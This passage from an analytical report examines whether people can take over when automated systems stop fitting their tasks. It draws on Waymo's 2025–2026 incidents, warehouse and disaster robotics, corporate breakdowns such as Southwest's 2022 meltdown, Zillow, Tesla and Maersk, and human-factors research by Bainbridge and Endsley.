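Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. He would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The label matters for staffing because a level 3 system needs a person who is ready. On Smith's reading, a shortage of assistants during a blackout would therefore be a fault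 in the driving system itself and not just poor service.

Interiano, who runs government relations at the truck developer Aurora, describes a stricter design. If an assistant fails to respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo described something similar for a car that loses its connection. But Waymo attributed the problems during the blackout to slow answers rather than lost connections, so this fallback seems not to have covered cars that were still connected and waiting for an answer.

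Requiring every car to pull over after a minute without an answer would help on some streets, though it would not always be safe. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her 20 feet. The best place to stop depends on what is around the car, and companies have remote assistants to make that kind of judgement.

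### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. The person who answers must know the car's situation. The same limit applies to the car's voice link, which a firefighter standing beside the car can use. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local officials can draw an electronic boundary around an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

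These rules address the 53-minute hold, but only part of the underlying problem. The fire department's deputy chief told city supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car, so a firefighter who gets through in 30 seconds may still have to move it. The 30-second limit also applies only to calls from responders, not to requests from cars. A company could meet it by reassigning assistants from car requests to the phones. In the hypothetical blackout above, reassigning ten of the 70 assistants would raise each car's wait from about eight minutes to nearly eleven.

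A new reporting rule has a similar gap. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", which California defines as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues does not count. Under that definition, the December blackout would have produced about 60 reports and left out the other 1,500 long stops. Regulators who want to know whether a company has enough assistants would do better to ask for the waiting times.

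The DMV also gained milder penalties. Before April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit the size of a fleet, or where, when and in what weather the cars drive.

### What Waymo changed

In the months after the blackout, Waymo sent its cars an update with more information about power cuts, trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the city's supervisors that the company now keeps a line open for large events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, 2026). He could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

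According to Wang, Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so the cars no longer need to contact an assistant at each dark signal. This is an override, since people change one input and the cars keep driving. One decision replaces thousands of separate answers, so the size of the fleet hardly matters. However, a mistaken message would also reach every car at once.

Supervisor Myrna Melgar was not persuaded. She told KQED that the company's support was not adequate for disasters, although "It's adequate for the day-to-day."

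### The Fourth of July

The next large failure came after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic around the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody reported any injuries, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear the cars. Two other Waymo cars caught fire after driving over small fireworks in the road.

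Waymo did not cause all of this. More people came than the city had expected, many of them by car, and *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) lists the volume of traffic as one of several causes. The letter that blamed Waymo came from a competitor. An electric taxi with a human driver would also have run down its battery in an hours-long jam, though the driver might have parked before the battery was empty.

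For Sheffi's argument, the important difference from December is that a fix for one disruption did not help with the next, because telling cars about a power cut does not charge their batteries. However, the Fourth of July is predictable, and planners could have fully charged the cars beforehand or kept them out of the area. That would also be human intervention, but before the event rather than during it. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the city's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

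### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents of 2026 are more worrying than the blackout because the cars kept driving instead of stopping and sending requests. On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the DMV imposed restrictions. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites federal records of at least eight more cases in which cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

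The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard. Another reason was that a car appeared to try to get round a highway patrol officer's rolling traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had operated on them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

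Regulators described the fault as a failure to recognise closed lanes properly. If a car does not recognise that a lane is closed, nothing prompts it to contact an assistant, so having more assistants would not help. Calibrated methods for asking for help have the same weakness when a robot is confident and wrong. P3, the premise that a system neither adapts nor detects the problem in time, held here even though roadworks are common. People outside the car noticed the problem, and the engineers' first repair did not work.

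On 19 November Waymo recalled the software in more than 4,400 cars. It filed one recall for closed freeway lanes and another for junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The second is also relevant to blackouts, because in December 2025 police had to direct traffic at junctions where the signals were dark. A car that can handle a dark signal may therefore also have to follow an officer's directions.

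Waymo kept its taxis on ordinary streets and stopped using freeways, rather than having people take over the freeway driving. Sheffi's sentence about a person taking over leaves out this option of shrinking the task until the machine fits it again. Passengers lose some time, but the company doesn't have to find thousands of drivers.

### Fewer crashes, new obstructions

Even so, the cars drive at least as well as people on an ordinary day. Waymo reported that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 88 per cent fewer in San Francisco alone. The company made these comparisons itself and published them before the freeway incidents of 2026. But the difference is so large that the cars would still have had fewer of these crashes even if the estimate for human drivers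 were a fair amount too high.

The incidents should also be judged against the size of the service. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

So P4, the premise that a person would do better, fails for most of the miles these cars drive. Replacing them with human drivers every day to guard against a blackout would probably cause more serious injuries. The case for a human driver is much stronger in particular situations, such as a junction where an officer is directing traffic or a lane closed with cones. Even there, the sources don't report how many human drivers made the same mistakes, and human drivers were also stuck in San Francisco's jams.

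Crash rates also leave out harms such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found a lower risk of many kinds of crash but new trouble for emergency services. A city that judges the cars on injuries can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a fire chief who looks at the same events and judges them on emergency access.

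Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, proposes judging the robotaxi and its remote assistant as a single system. That seems right, because either can make the other fail. In the blackout, cars that could often cope without help sent their assistants too many requests. At the stopped school bus in Austin, the car acted on wrong information from its assistant, although every company had assured Senator Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice.

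### Warehouses

A warehouse robot works in a more orderly place than a taxi, but the things it handles keep changing. In *Working With Robots in a Post-Pandemic World*, Beane and Brynjolfsson (2020) describe warehouses that receive daily truckloads of perfume, clothing, ostrich jerky and wooden toys. Older robots needed stable products and lighting. By 2020, the best systems for picking items out of bins could often handle new objects, positions or lighting. The two researchers observed robot makers and their customers, conducted hundreds of interviews, and found that companies rarely adapted well to these robots, mainly because adapting meant redesigning the work around them.

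These warehouses still needed people to handle exceptions and invent new procedures. In one example, the maker of a robotic system that bagged returned clothes supplied an employee to look after it, resolve its exceptions and teach the warehouse staff how to work with it. This kind of human help is a permanent part of the job and is very different from intervention after a disruption.

The pandemic disrupted these warehouses in a way that suited machines. Orders doubled, tripled or rose tenfold, while the work of moving and sorting boxes stayed much the same. Managers also struggled to find and keep workers, and some said they would accept a robot that was only 85 per cent as fast and good as a person if they could count on it. A disruption that keeps people at home weakens P5 just when Sheffi's argument depends on it, as the banks found with their skilled staff.

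The managers wanted equipment they could change quickly. They bought conveyors, sorting machines and automatic carts that arrive on a pallet or two and are ready after a weekend. They avoided large automated storage systems, which can cost $10 million and take ten months to install. Buying equipment this way limits the damage from P1, since no single machine has to suit the next five years, but somebody still has to decide on each new arrangement. When the warehouses needed to keep workers apart, the maintenance crew at every site put up movable plexiglass screens within days.

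How many people a picking robot needs depends on how often it fails, and an average can mislead here as well. Suppose an arm attempts 500 picks an hour and needs help with 1 per cent of them, and a worker takes 30 seconds to sort out each one. That is two and a half minutes of work an hour, so one worker could in principle look after 24 arms. If a supplier changes its packaging and the arm now fails on 10 per cent of those items, the effect depends on how many there are:

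| Share of items in new packaging | Failed picks per arm per hour | Arms one worker can look after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 24 |
| A tenth | 9.5 | 12 |
| All | 50 | 2 |

These rates are invented, but they show why a buyer should ask for separate intervention rates for familiar and new items, and for some idea of how fast the rate for new items falls. She could not work out from a single rate for the whole year how many workers to have ready in the week when the packaging changes.

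Human takeover is easier in a warehouse than in a driverless taxi because a worker is usually a few steps away and can pick up the item herself in seconds. If she is busy, the robot can often leave the item and go on to the next. A failed pick is also less disruptive than a stalled taxi, which can hold up an ambulance.

### Disaster sites

Collapsed buildings and flooded valleys are the clearest examples of unstructured environments, and people there controlled the robots from the start instead of taking over after a failure. Robin Murphy's *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* shows robots at work in disasters and points out that people were operating all of them remotely. Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, has seen this first-hand through her work with a centre that takes robots to disasters.

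She gives several reasons. A robot in these conditions has great difficulty making decisions in real time. Maps and plans are likely to be wrong because the structure has changed. People also notice things on the screen that nobody asked the robot to look for, such as a detail that will matter when rescuers have to get someone out. Several specialists often watch the same picture at once. Some of the robots had automatic functions, but the operators turned them off.

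This supports Sheffi's general view that unfamiliar settings need people. It is weaker evidence for P4 than it looks, because an operator's decision to switch off the automation shows what she trusted, but not whether she or the automation would have done better. The operator was also in control from the start, so this was not a takeover. Murphy's examples date from 2007 to 2019, before the robot-control models described earlier existed, so they can't show how much a current robot could do by itself in the rubble.

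Her analysis of the operators has probably aged better. She lists five things that can differ from normal: the robot, the mission, the robot's workspace, the operator, and the operator's workspace. A job is *novel* if any of these has changed. It is an *emergency* if the operator's capacity has also fallen, for example from exhaustion or fear.

| Deployment | Robot and mission | Conditions for the operators |
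|---|---|---|
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Existing robot, different mission | Jet lag, stress, protective suits and a major second earthquake |
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | Existing robots, familiar missions | Tiredness, slightly rusty skills, pressure over costs |
| Kilauea eruption, 2018 | Existing robot, familiar mission | Night work in an unsafe place, extreme tiredness |

In all three cases, the operators were below their best when the work was hardest. Sheffi treats the person as a fixed resource that a company can call on when the machine no longer fits its task. Murphy's cases suggest that the same event can make both the person and the machine less fit for the task. In her view, the worst thing to do in an emergency is to try something new. This implies a risk for any company whose staff would first practise manual control on the day they need it.

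Disaster robots also have more people per machine than driverless taxis do. Waymo has one assistant for dozens of cars. Murphy estimates that unstructured environments roughly double an operator's mental workload, and that two people working together are nine times as effective as one. If a blackout or a flood makes city streets more like a disaster site, each car may need more attention just when more cars need help. The calculation with 70 assistants left this out because it used one minute for every request. If the blackout requests took two minutes each, the average wait would rise from about 8 minutes to 22.

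Image-analysis software has also had trouble at disaster sites. In 2015, floods left 21 people missing along five miles of the Blanco River in Texas, and volunteers with drones collected far more detailed images than searchers could easily examine. Murphy reports that computer vision did not work across different seasons and vegetation, and contrasts the Blanco in June with a Texas lake in February. This is ordinary distribution shift, and the searchers had no time to collect new training data.

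She still sees a role for automation in rescue work, but asks that it be reliable, that operators can see what it is doing, and that it cover the whole task instead of only the easy part. She also wants it to come with its expected rates of missed detections and false alarms. With those rates, a search team on the river could have decided which stretches a person needed to look at again.

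## Case reports: companies whose automated operations stopped fitting

Regulators, reporters and the companies themselves have described seven breakdowns between 2011 and 2025 in enough detail to compare what changed, what the automated system did, who took over, how well they did and what it cost. Two of them, at General Motors and Maersk, are among Sheffi's examples. The best documented happened at a US airline over Christmas.

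### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A winter storm reached Denver, Southwest's largest station, on the evening of 21 December 2022 and disrupted Chicago Midway, its second largest, the next day. The airline cancelled nearly all its flights at both airports until 23 December. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), told a Senate committee that a quarter of the airline's flight crews start and finish their work at those two airports. Their assignments generally last three days and take them across the network, so a crew that couldn't leave Denver on Thursday was missing from some other city on Friday.

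Southwest used one program to reroute its aircraft and another to repair its crew schedules. The crew program worked well in ordinary disruptions, but it could repair a crew member's schedule only before that person's next assignment began, as Watterson told investors (MarketBeat transcript). Once the assignment had begun, a scheduler had to update the record by hand before the program could use that person to cover any other flight.

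An example with invented rates shows why this limit was so dangerous. Suppose schedulers can repair 200 schedules an hour with the program but only 50 by hand, and a broken schedule goes out of date within an hour. If the storm breaks 250 schedules an hour, the schedulers are 50 behind after the first hour. Repairing those 50 by hand takes the whole second hour, and by then the 250 new ones are out of date too. The schedulers now have five hours of manual work waiting, although the storm exceeded their capacity with the program by only a quarter.

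Something like this seems to have happened from about 24 December, when the schedulers fell back on what Watterson called "fully manual mode". Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, described the disruption to the same committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. As in the Waymo blackout, requests came in faster than people could answer them. Schedulers told the dispatchers that they could not deal with any more enquiries. They had lost track of some crews, and pilots who phoned in to report their location could spend hours on hold. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying, and the airline flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition planes and crews.

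Murray added that nearly all of the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. The union had a dispute with management, but Southwest also says it was fully staffed. It had enough pilots and planes, but its schedulers could not match them quickly enough.

On 26 December, managers decided to cut the schedule by about two-thirds for three days. This worked, and the airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December. In the invented example, cutting flights by two-thirds would reduce new breakages to about 83 an hour. The schedulers could repair those in 25 minutes of each hour and spend the rest on the backlog, clearing it in about nine hours. Murray objected that the real cut was crude and broke many more crew assignments. Even so, the airline recovered only after it had greatly reduced the schedulers' workload.

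### What the storm cost, and who was to blame

Southwest cancelled more than 16,700 flights. Southwest Airlines (2023) put the pre-tax cost for the last quarter of 2022 at about $800 million, with roughly $410 million in lost revenue and $390 million in extra expenses. Southwest Airlines' *1st Quarter 2023 Financial Results* (2023) reports another $380 million or so, mostly because customers cancelled return trips or booked less. The total was nearly $1.2 billion.

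The airline also received a $140 million penalty, which the government called 30 times larger than any it had previously imposed for consumer protection violations (U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023)). The penalty was for an overwhelmed call centre, late flight notifications and late refunds (U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023)), although people often cite it as a judgement on the crew software. The department closed a separate inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding.

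P5, the premise that enough people can take over in time, also failed at the call centre. Passengers who needed to rebook waited more than two hours on average, and some got only a busy signal.

Southwest had to pay only $35 million of the penalty in cash to the Treasury. In December 2025 the department waived the last $11 million because Southwest had invested $112.4 million in its operations control centre and risen to third of ten airlines for punctuality (U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025)).

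Southwest and the union disagree about whether technology was at fault. The airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, told investors that its processes and technology "generally worked as designed", according to Equibles. Murray said the union had been warning about crew scheduling since 2014. He also pointed to October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida set off a similar failure that led to 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million.

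These accounts differ less than they seem to. The software worked as designed, but its designers had not planned for thousands of schedules that were already out of date. This matches P1 and P2 well, since the system was fitted to a bounded task and a change took the task outside those bounds. But Southwest also had a shortage of de-icing equipment, which is a separate problem from the software's missing function. In its own review, Southwest Airlines (2023) lists three root causes: too little winter equipment at key airports, manual processes that couldn't keep pace with the cancellations, and poor communication between teams.

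In response, Southwest trained a reserve of employees to help the schedulers in extreme weather, which strengthens P5. But its software supplier also added the missing function for working through a backlog of broken schedules, so people should have less to take over in the next storm.

### Zillow, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast what each home would sell for some months later. Michigan Public (2021) reported that house prices had risen very fast during the pandemic, and that in the third quarter of 2021 the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032.

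Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow had stopped signing new contracts by then, so most of those losses probably came from purchases it had already agreed to. A company may therefore still have to honour a failing system's earlier decisions after switching it off.

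Zillow closed its home-buying business rather than hand the pricing to people, and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Human valuers would have had to price more than 100 purchases a day, and the case does not show that they would have paid less.

Barton's explanation emphasizes forecasting, but the size of the loss also depended on how many homes Zillow chose to buy. The write-down averages about $31,000 a home across all 9,680 purchases. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by roughly 8 per cent. Zillow would have lost about $31 million if it had made the same error on 1,000 homes.

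Managers had chosen to grow the business quickly. Its revenue was up 531 per cent on the year before, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Barton said that further expansion would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile, a judgement about how much risk to take as well as the quality of a forecast.

The company had also bought more homes than it could process. When it first paused its purchases in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and other limits on its capacity and did not mention forecasting. Backlogs and forecasting errors can make each other worse. Suppose a program overestimates the growth in prices by one percentage point a month. The company then overpays by about 3 per cent on a home it resells after three months. If the builders are late and the sale takes six months, it overpays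 by about 6 per cent, even though the program's monthly error is the same.

A company can lose money in this business even if its forecasts are right on average. If two homes are each worth $400,000 and a program offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other, the second owner is much more likely to accept, leaving the company with the home it overpaid for. The company would need to lower all its bids to compensate. A human buyer whose offers had similar errors would have the same problem.

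Zillow is therefore a fair example of P2, but it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the forecasts becoming less accurate. The company might have survived the same errors with fewer homes, faster renovations or a larger safety margin in its offers.

### Tesla, 2018

Tesla struggled with a new product, the Model 3, its first mass-market car. It had built a heavily automated line and wanted to make 5,000 of the cars a week, but by April 2018 it was making 2,270, Korosec (2018) reported.

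Tesla (2018) admitted to shareholders that it had added "too much automation too quickly". It brought back manual or partly manual work in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and two steps of final assembly. Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) describes a robot Tesla had come to regret, which placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Elon Musk, the chief executive, called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "Humans are underrated" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

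This is a takeover in the strict sense, since workers did tasks that Tesla had built machines to do. Output then rose, and in the last week of June the factory made roughly 7,000 vehicles, by which time the Model 3 had begun to earn a small gross margin (Tesla (2018)). That total includes two older models, so it can't be compared directly with the 2,270. Tesla was also shutting the line at intervals to improve it, and nobody has separated the effect of the extra workers from that of better machines. The company's record loss of $710 million in the first quarter also had many causes.

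Tesla's robots had never fitted their task, so the case supports Damiani's advice at Moderna, to automate a process only once it is stable, more than it supports the idea that a disruption makes good automation unsuitable. Tesla also called the manual work temporary and said it intended to return to full automation. A person can be the best choice for a job while engineers are still working out how to do it, but that can change within a year.

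### General Motors, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami in Japan on Friday 11 March 2011 cut off many of the world's carmakers from suppliers. By early Sunday, Bill Hurles, who ran General Motors' supply chain, was in the company's "War Room" with his team, relying on news broadcasts and what some suppliers could tell them, according to Michigan Public's *Saving GM* (2011).

Within four days GM had set up crisis rooms at its engineering centre in Warren, Michigan, according to the Tuck School of Business. Engineers filled two conference rooms and a basement, where they tracked the problem with maps, dry-erase boards and colour codes (Supply Chain Digital's *GM fit to handle supply chain disaster*). GM spent only about 2 per cent of its parts budget in Japan, but a factory can't finish a car without every essential part, and a single unresolved shortage could have held up 75,000 vehicles.

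The team of several hundred people identified 118 products at risk and took a few weeks to discover 33 of them. A manufacturer normally deals with its direct suppliers and may know little about the companies that supply them. Nagurney (2011), in *How General Motors Crisis Managed the Japan Supply Chain Disruptions*, notes that companies were tracing parts through their suppliers' own suppliers. The team missed such risks at first, and an ordering program with records only of direct suppliers would have missed them too.

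Nagurney, a supply chain researcher summarising a report in the *New York Times*, credits the team with resolving the crisis. *GM Blames Layoffs on Earthquake but Should Look in the Mirror* (Graban, 2011) reports that GM still suspended work at its plant in Shreveport, Louisiana, and laid off workers at another in New York State. Graban, who advises companies on manufacturing, thought GM was to blame for relying on just-in-time deliveries from the other side of the world.

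GM also turned the emergency work into a routine. Haney (2016), in *Supply Chain Risk Management*, relays a report that a Japanese earthquake in April 2016 did the company far less damage than it could have, thanks to tools from 2011. These include a weekly global call at 5:30 a.m., monitoring of suppliers three steps up the chain, and priority for the most profitable vehicles when parts are scarce. The two earthquakes differed, so the comparison is loose.

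The crisis team is probably the best example of people doing well. In a few weeks, several hundred people pieced together information that nobody had collected before. A company that has since collected this information could give much of the monitoring to software.

### Marks & Spencer, Asahi and Maersk

A cyberattack switches the software off instead of making it unsuitable, so it can't test P4. It does show how much of a modern business people can run by hand, which is relevant to P5.

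Hackers attacked Marks & Spencer, the British food and clothing retailer, around Easter 2025, and it took some of its systems offline to protect customers and suppliers. *M&S First-Half Profit Hammered by Impact of Cyber Hack* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that the company suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks, while staff allocated food to the shops by hand. According to Retail Insight Network, the manual allocation led to more waste and more marked-down food.

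M&S's clothing and homeware sales fell by 42.9 per cent online over the half-year, but by only 3.4 per cent in shops (Newswav's *M&S profits plunge after costly cyber attack*). Shops could work manually because they already had people, shelves and tills, and customers could find the clothes themselves, whereas staff had no manual version of the website to switch to.

Reported costs differ because they measure different things. Marks & Spencer's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) gives an adjusted profit of £184.1 million, down £229 million from the year before. The chief executive said in a transcript from MarketBeat (2025) that this profit includes £100 million of insurance money. Without it, profit would have been about £84 million, or £329 million less than the year before.

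The company had estimated in May that the attack would reduce its operating profit for the year by about £300 million. It also expected about £136 million in direct charges, such as recovery work (Sharecast News (2025)). The chief executive said the impact was broadly in line with the May estimate. Newswav concludes that the attack cost less than expected, but it compares the £300 million with the £136 million, which excludes lost sales.

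The Japanese brewer Asahi took longer to recover. On 29 September 2025 Asahi Group Holdings (2025) announced that a cyberattack had stopped its orders, shipments and call centres in Japan. The attack also halted its Japanese factories (Claims Journal's *Asahi Blames Ransomware for Crippling Japanese Beer Plants* (2025)). By 3 October staff were processing some orders by hand, but the company still could not receive external emails (The Star's *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (2025)).

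Mathieu's *Asahi begins gradual factory restarts following cyberattack disruption* (2025) reported that several factories had restarted by 7 October, but people were still handling all orders and shipping manually. In December, Asahi was aiming to restore its logistics by February 2026, more than four months after the attack, and had postponed two sets of financial results (Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025)). Brewing resumed within days or weeks, but the order and shipping systems took much longer to restore.

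Maersk did well by comparison after the 2017 malware attack. Its staff handled about 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand for ten days while its technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications (SecurityWeek). The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that such a rebuild normally takes at least six months (Supply Chain Dive). The attack still cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

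The 80 per cent figure deserves some caution. It comes from Snabe's remarks on a panel at Davos, and all the news reports that repeat it rely on that talk. It also measures only how much cargo Maersk moved, not how late the cargo was or how many containers went astray.

### When people coped

General Motors' team succeeded with a few weeks and a short list of parts, while Southwest's schedulers failed with a few hours and thousands of changes. The other cases only partly support the explanation that people do well when they have time, know the process and face few enough decisions. Zillow is not in the table because nobody took over there.

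| Company | Time people had | Size of the job | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Days to weeks | 118 products, with hundreds of staff | Crisis resolved, with some stoppages |
| Tesla | Months | A few stages of one production line | Output rose, for several possible reasons |
| Maersk | Almost none | A large ship docking every 15 minutes | About 80% of normal volume |
| Marks & Spencer food | Very little | Stock for its food shops | More waste and gaps on shelves |
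| Asahi | Almost none | Orders and shipping across Japan | Partial service for months |
| Southwest | Hours | Crew changes from 16,700 cancellations | Failed until the airline cut its flights |

Maersk is the exception. Its staff had a huge job and almost no time, yet they did fairly well, possibly because cargo can wait. A container that leaves a day late usually still has a buyer, but a crew that reaches the airport a day late has missed its flight, and the next crew may be waiting for the same plane. In Ashby's terms, shipping has a larger buffer, so Maersk's staff could make more mistakes before customers noticed.

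The volume of work seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the process, though that knowledge is probably necessary. Southwest's schedulers were professionals who did this work every day, and they still failed. GM's team began with large gaps in its knowledge but had time to fill them. Reducing the volume also helped, as when Southwest cancelled flights in advance and Marks & Spencer closed its online shop.

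Six companies are too few to rule out other explanations. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may label the time "enough" because the people succeeded.

None of the seven cases shows Sheffi's full sequence, from P1 to P5. Southwest comes closest because a bounded system met a change it could not handle and people stepped in, but their takeover failed. At Tesla, people took over and output rose, but the machines had never worked properly. GM's people had no machine to replace, Zillow's managers closed the business, and the cyberattacks shut down software that may still have suited its task.

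### Why case reports can't show how often takeover helps

Reporters wrote about Southwest because it cancelled 16,700 flights. Airlines whose software coped with the same storm rarely become case studies, so a reader who knows only the published cases will overestimate how often automation fails.

Selective reporting can make automated systems seem far more prone to failure than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies go through a disruption, and their automated systems cope in 950 cases and fail in 50. If four-fifths of the failures reach the news but only one in 100 of the successes does, readers will see about 50 stories, 40 of them about failures. A reader who relied on those stories would put the failure rate at about 80 per cent, when it is actually 5 per cent. Reading more stories selected in the same way would not correct the error.

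These case reports leave out successes, but the Christmas storm provides some evidence of them. Murray told the Senate that other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble. He had a reason to stress this, since he wanted to show that Southwest's management was at fault. But Southwest says in its own review that the supplier built the new function for "us and other airlines", which suggests that the others had the same gap in their software but never fell far enough behind for it to matter.

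Southwest's program for rerouting aircraft was also a success, though it gets only a sentence or two in accounts of the crisis. Watterson said it solved every problem it was given during those nine days, but Murray complained that its plans took too little account of where the crews were.

Successful human interventions are missing from the record too. If a planner spots a bad order and corrects it, there is usually nothing for a reporter to cover. Case reports miss many occasions when people helped and many when automation needed no help, and the reports cannot show which group is larger. This bias clearly exaggerates how often P3 holds, but it could raise or lower an estimate of P4.

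Each case also lacks the comparison that P4 needs. Southwest's schedulers did badly by hand, but the airline might have done even worse if they had waited for the program. GM's team may have saved tens of thousands of vehicles, or some suppliers may have recovered in time without its help. The 75,000 figure is an estimate of what GM stood to lose, and nobody observed what would have happened without the team's work.

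Most of the accounts also come from people with a stake in the story. Southwest's executives wanted to reassure investors, the union wanted new systems and a larger say, and Maersk's chairman was praising his own staff's "heroic effort" at Davos (ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Their facts may still be right, and some statements, such as Tesla's admission to its shareholders, went against the speaker's own interests.

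A company could learn much more from its own records than outsiders can from its worst week. Southwest could list every storm of the past ten years, including those passengers have forgotten, and count how often its schedulers had to step in and what happened next. It could also run the upgraded program on the cancellations of December 2022, much as Wang and colleagues replayed a grocer's orders from 2020, to see how many crews it would have matched to flights before anyone had to assign them by hand.

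## Human-factors studies: whether people can take over when asked

Southwest's schedulers repaired crew assignments every day, but the Christmas storm still overwhelmed them. Many people who are supposed to take over from a machine are less prepared, because they have spent months watching it do the work. P5, the premise that enough people can take over in time, therefore depends partly on how watching affects their skills and attention. Psychologists and engineers have studied this for more than 40 years, mostly with plant operators, pilots and drivers.

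### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants.

Bainbridge argues that engineers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including faults and other abnormal conditions. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and she thinks both tasks are harder than they look.

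Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may control it no better than a beginner. Taking over is also harder because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

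An operator who takes over from an automated system has to remember how the plant behaves, and people are bad at recalling things they rarely use. She also has to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act at once makes her decision with very little information.

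Bainbridge cites evidence that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. And because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, she may have no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

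Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand, and she worried that the plants were relying on skills the next generation of staff would not have. The same worry applies to Sheffi's point that recovery depends on people who know how the work is done, because a company that automates well will gradually have fewer of them.

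Bainbridge thinks people can sometimes take over. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. People in their experiment made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They kept varying amounts of control until the system failed and they had to decide alone.

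The researchers measured *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Participants with more automation had lower awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. They had noticed the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason is that people process information less actively when they only have to follow a machine's decisions. For example, someone who only has to approve a choice between two roads can do so without comparing them.

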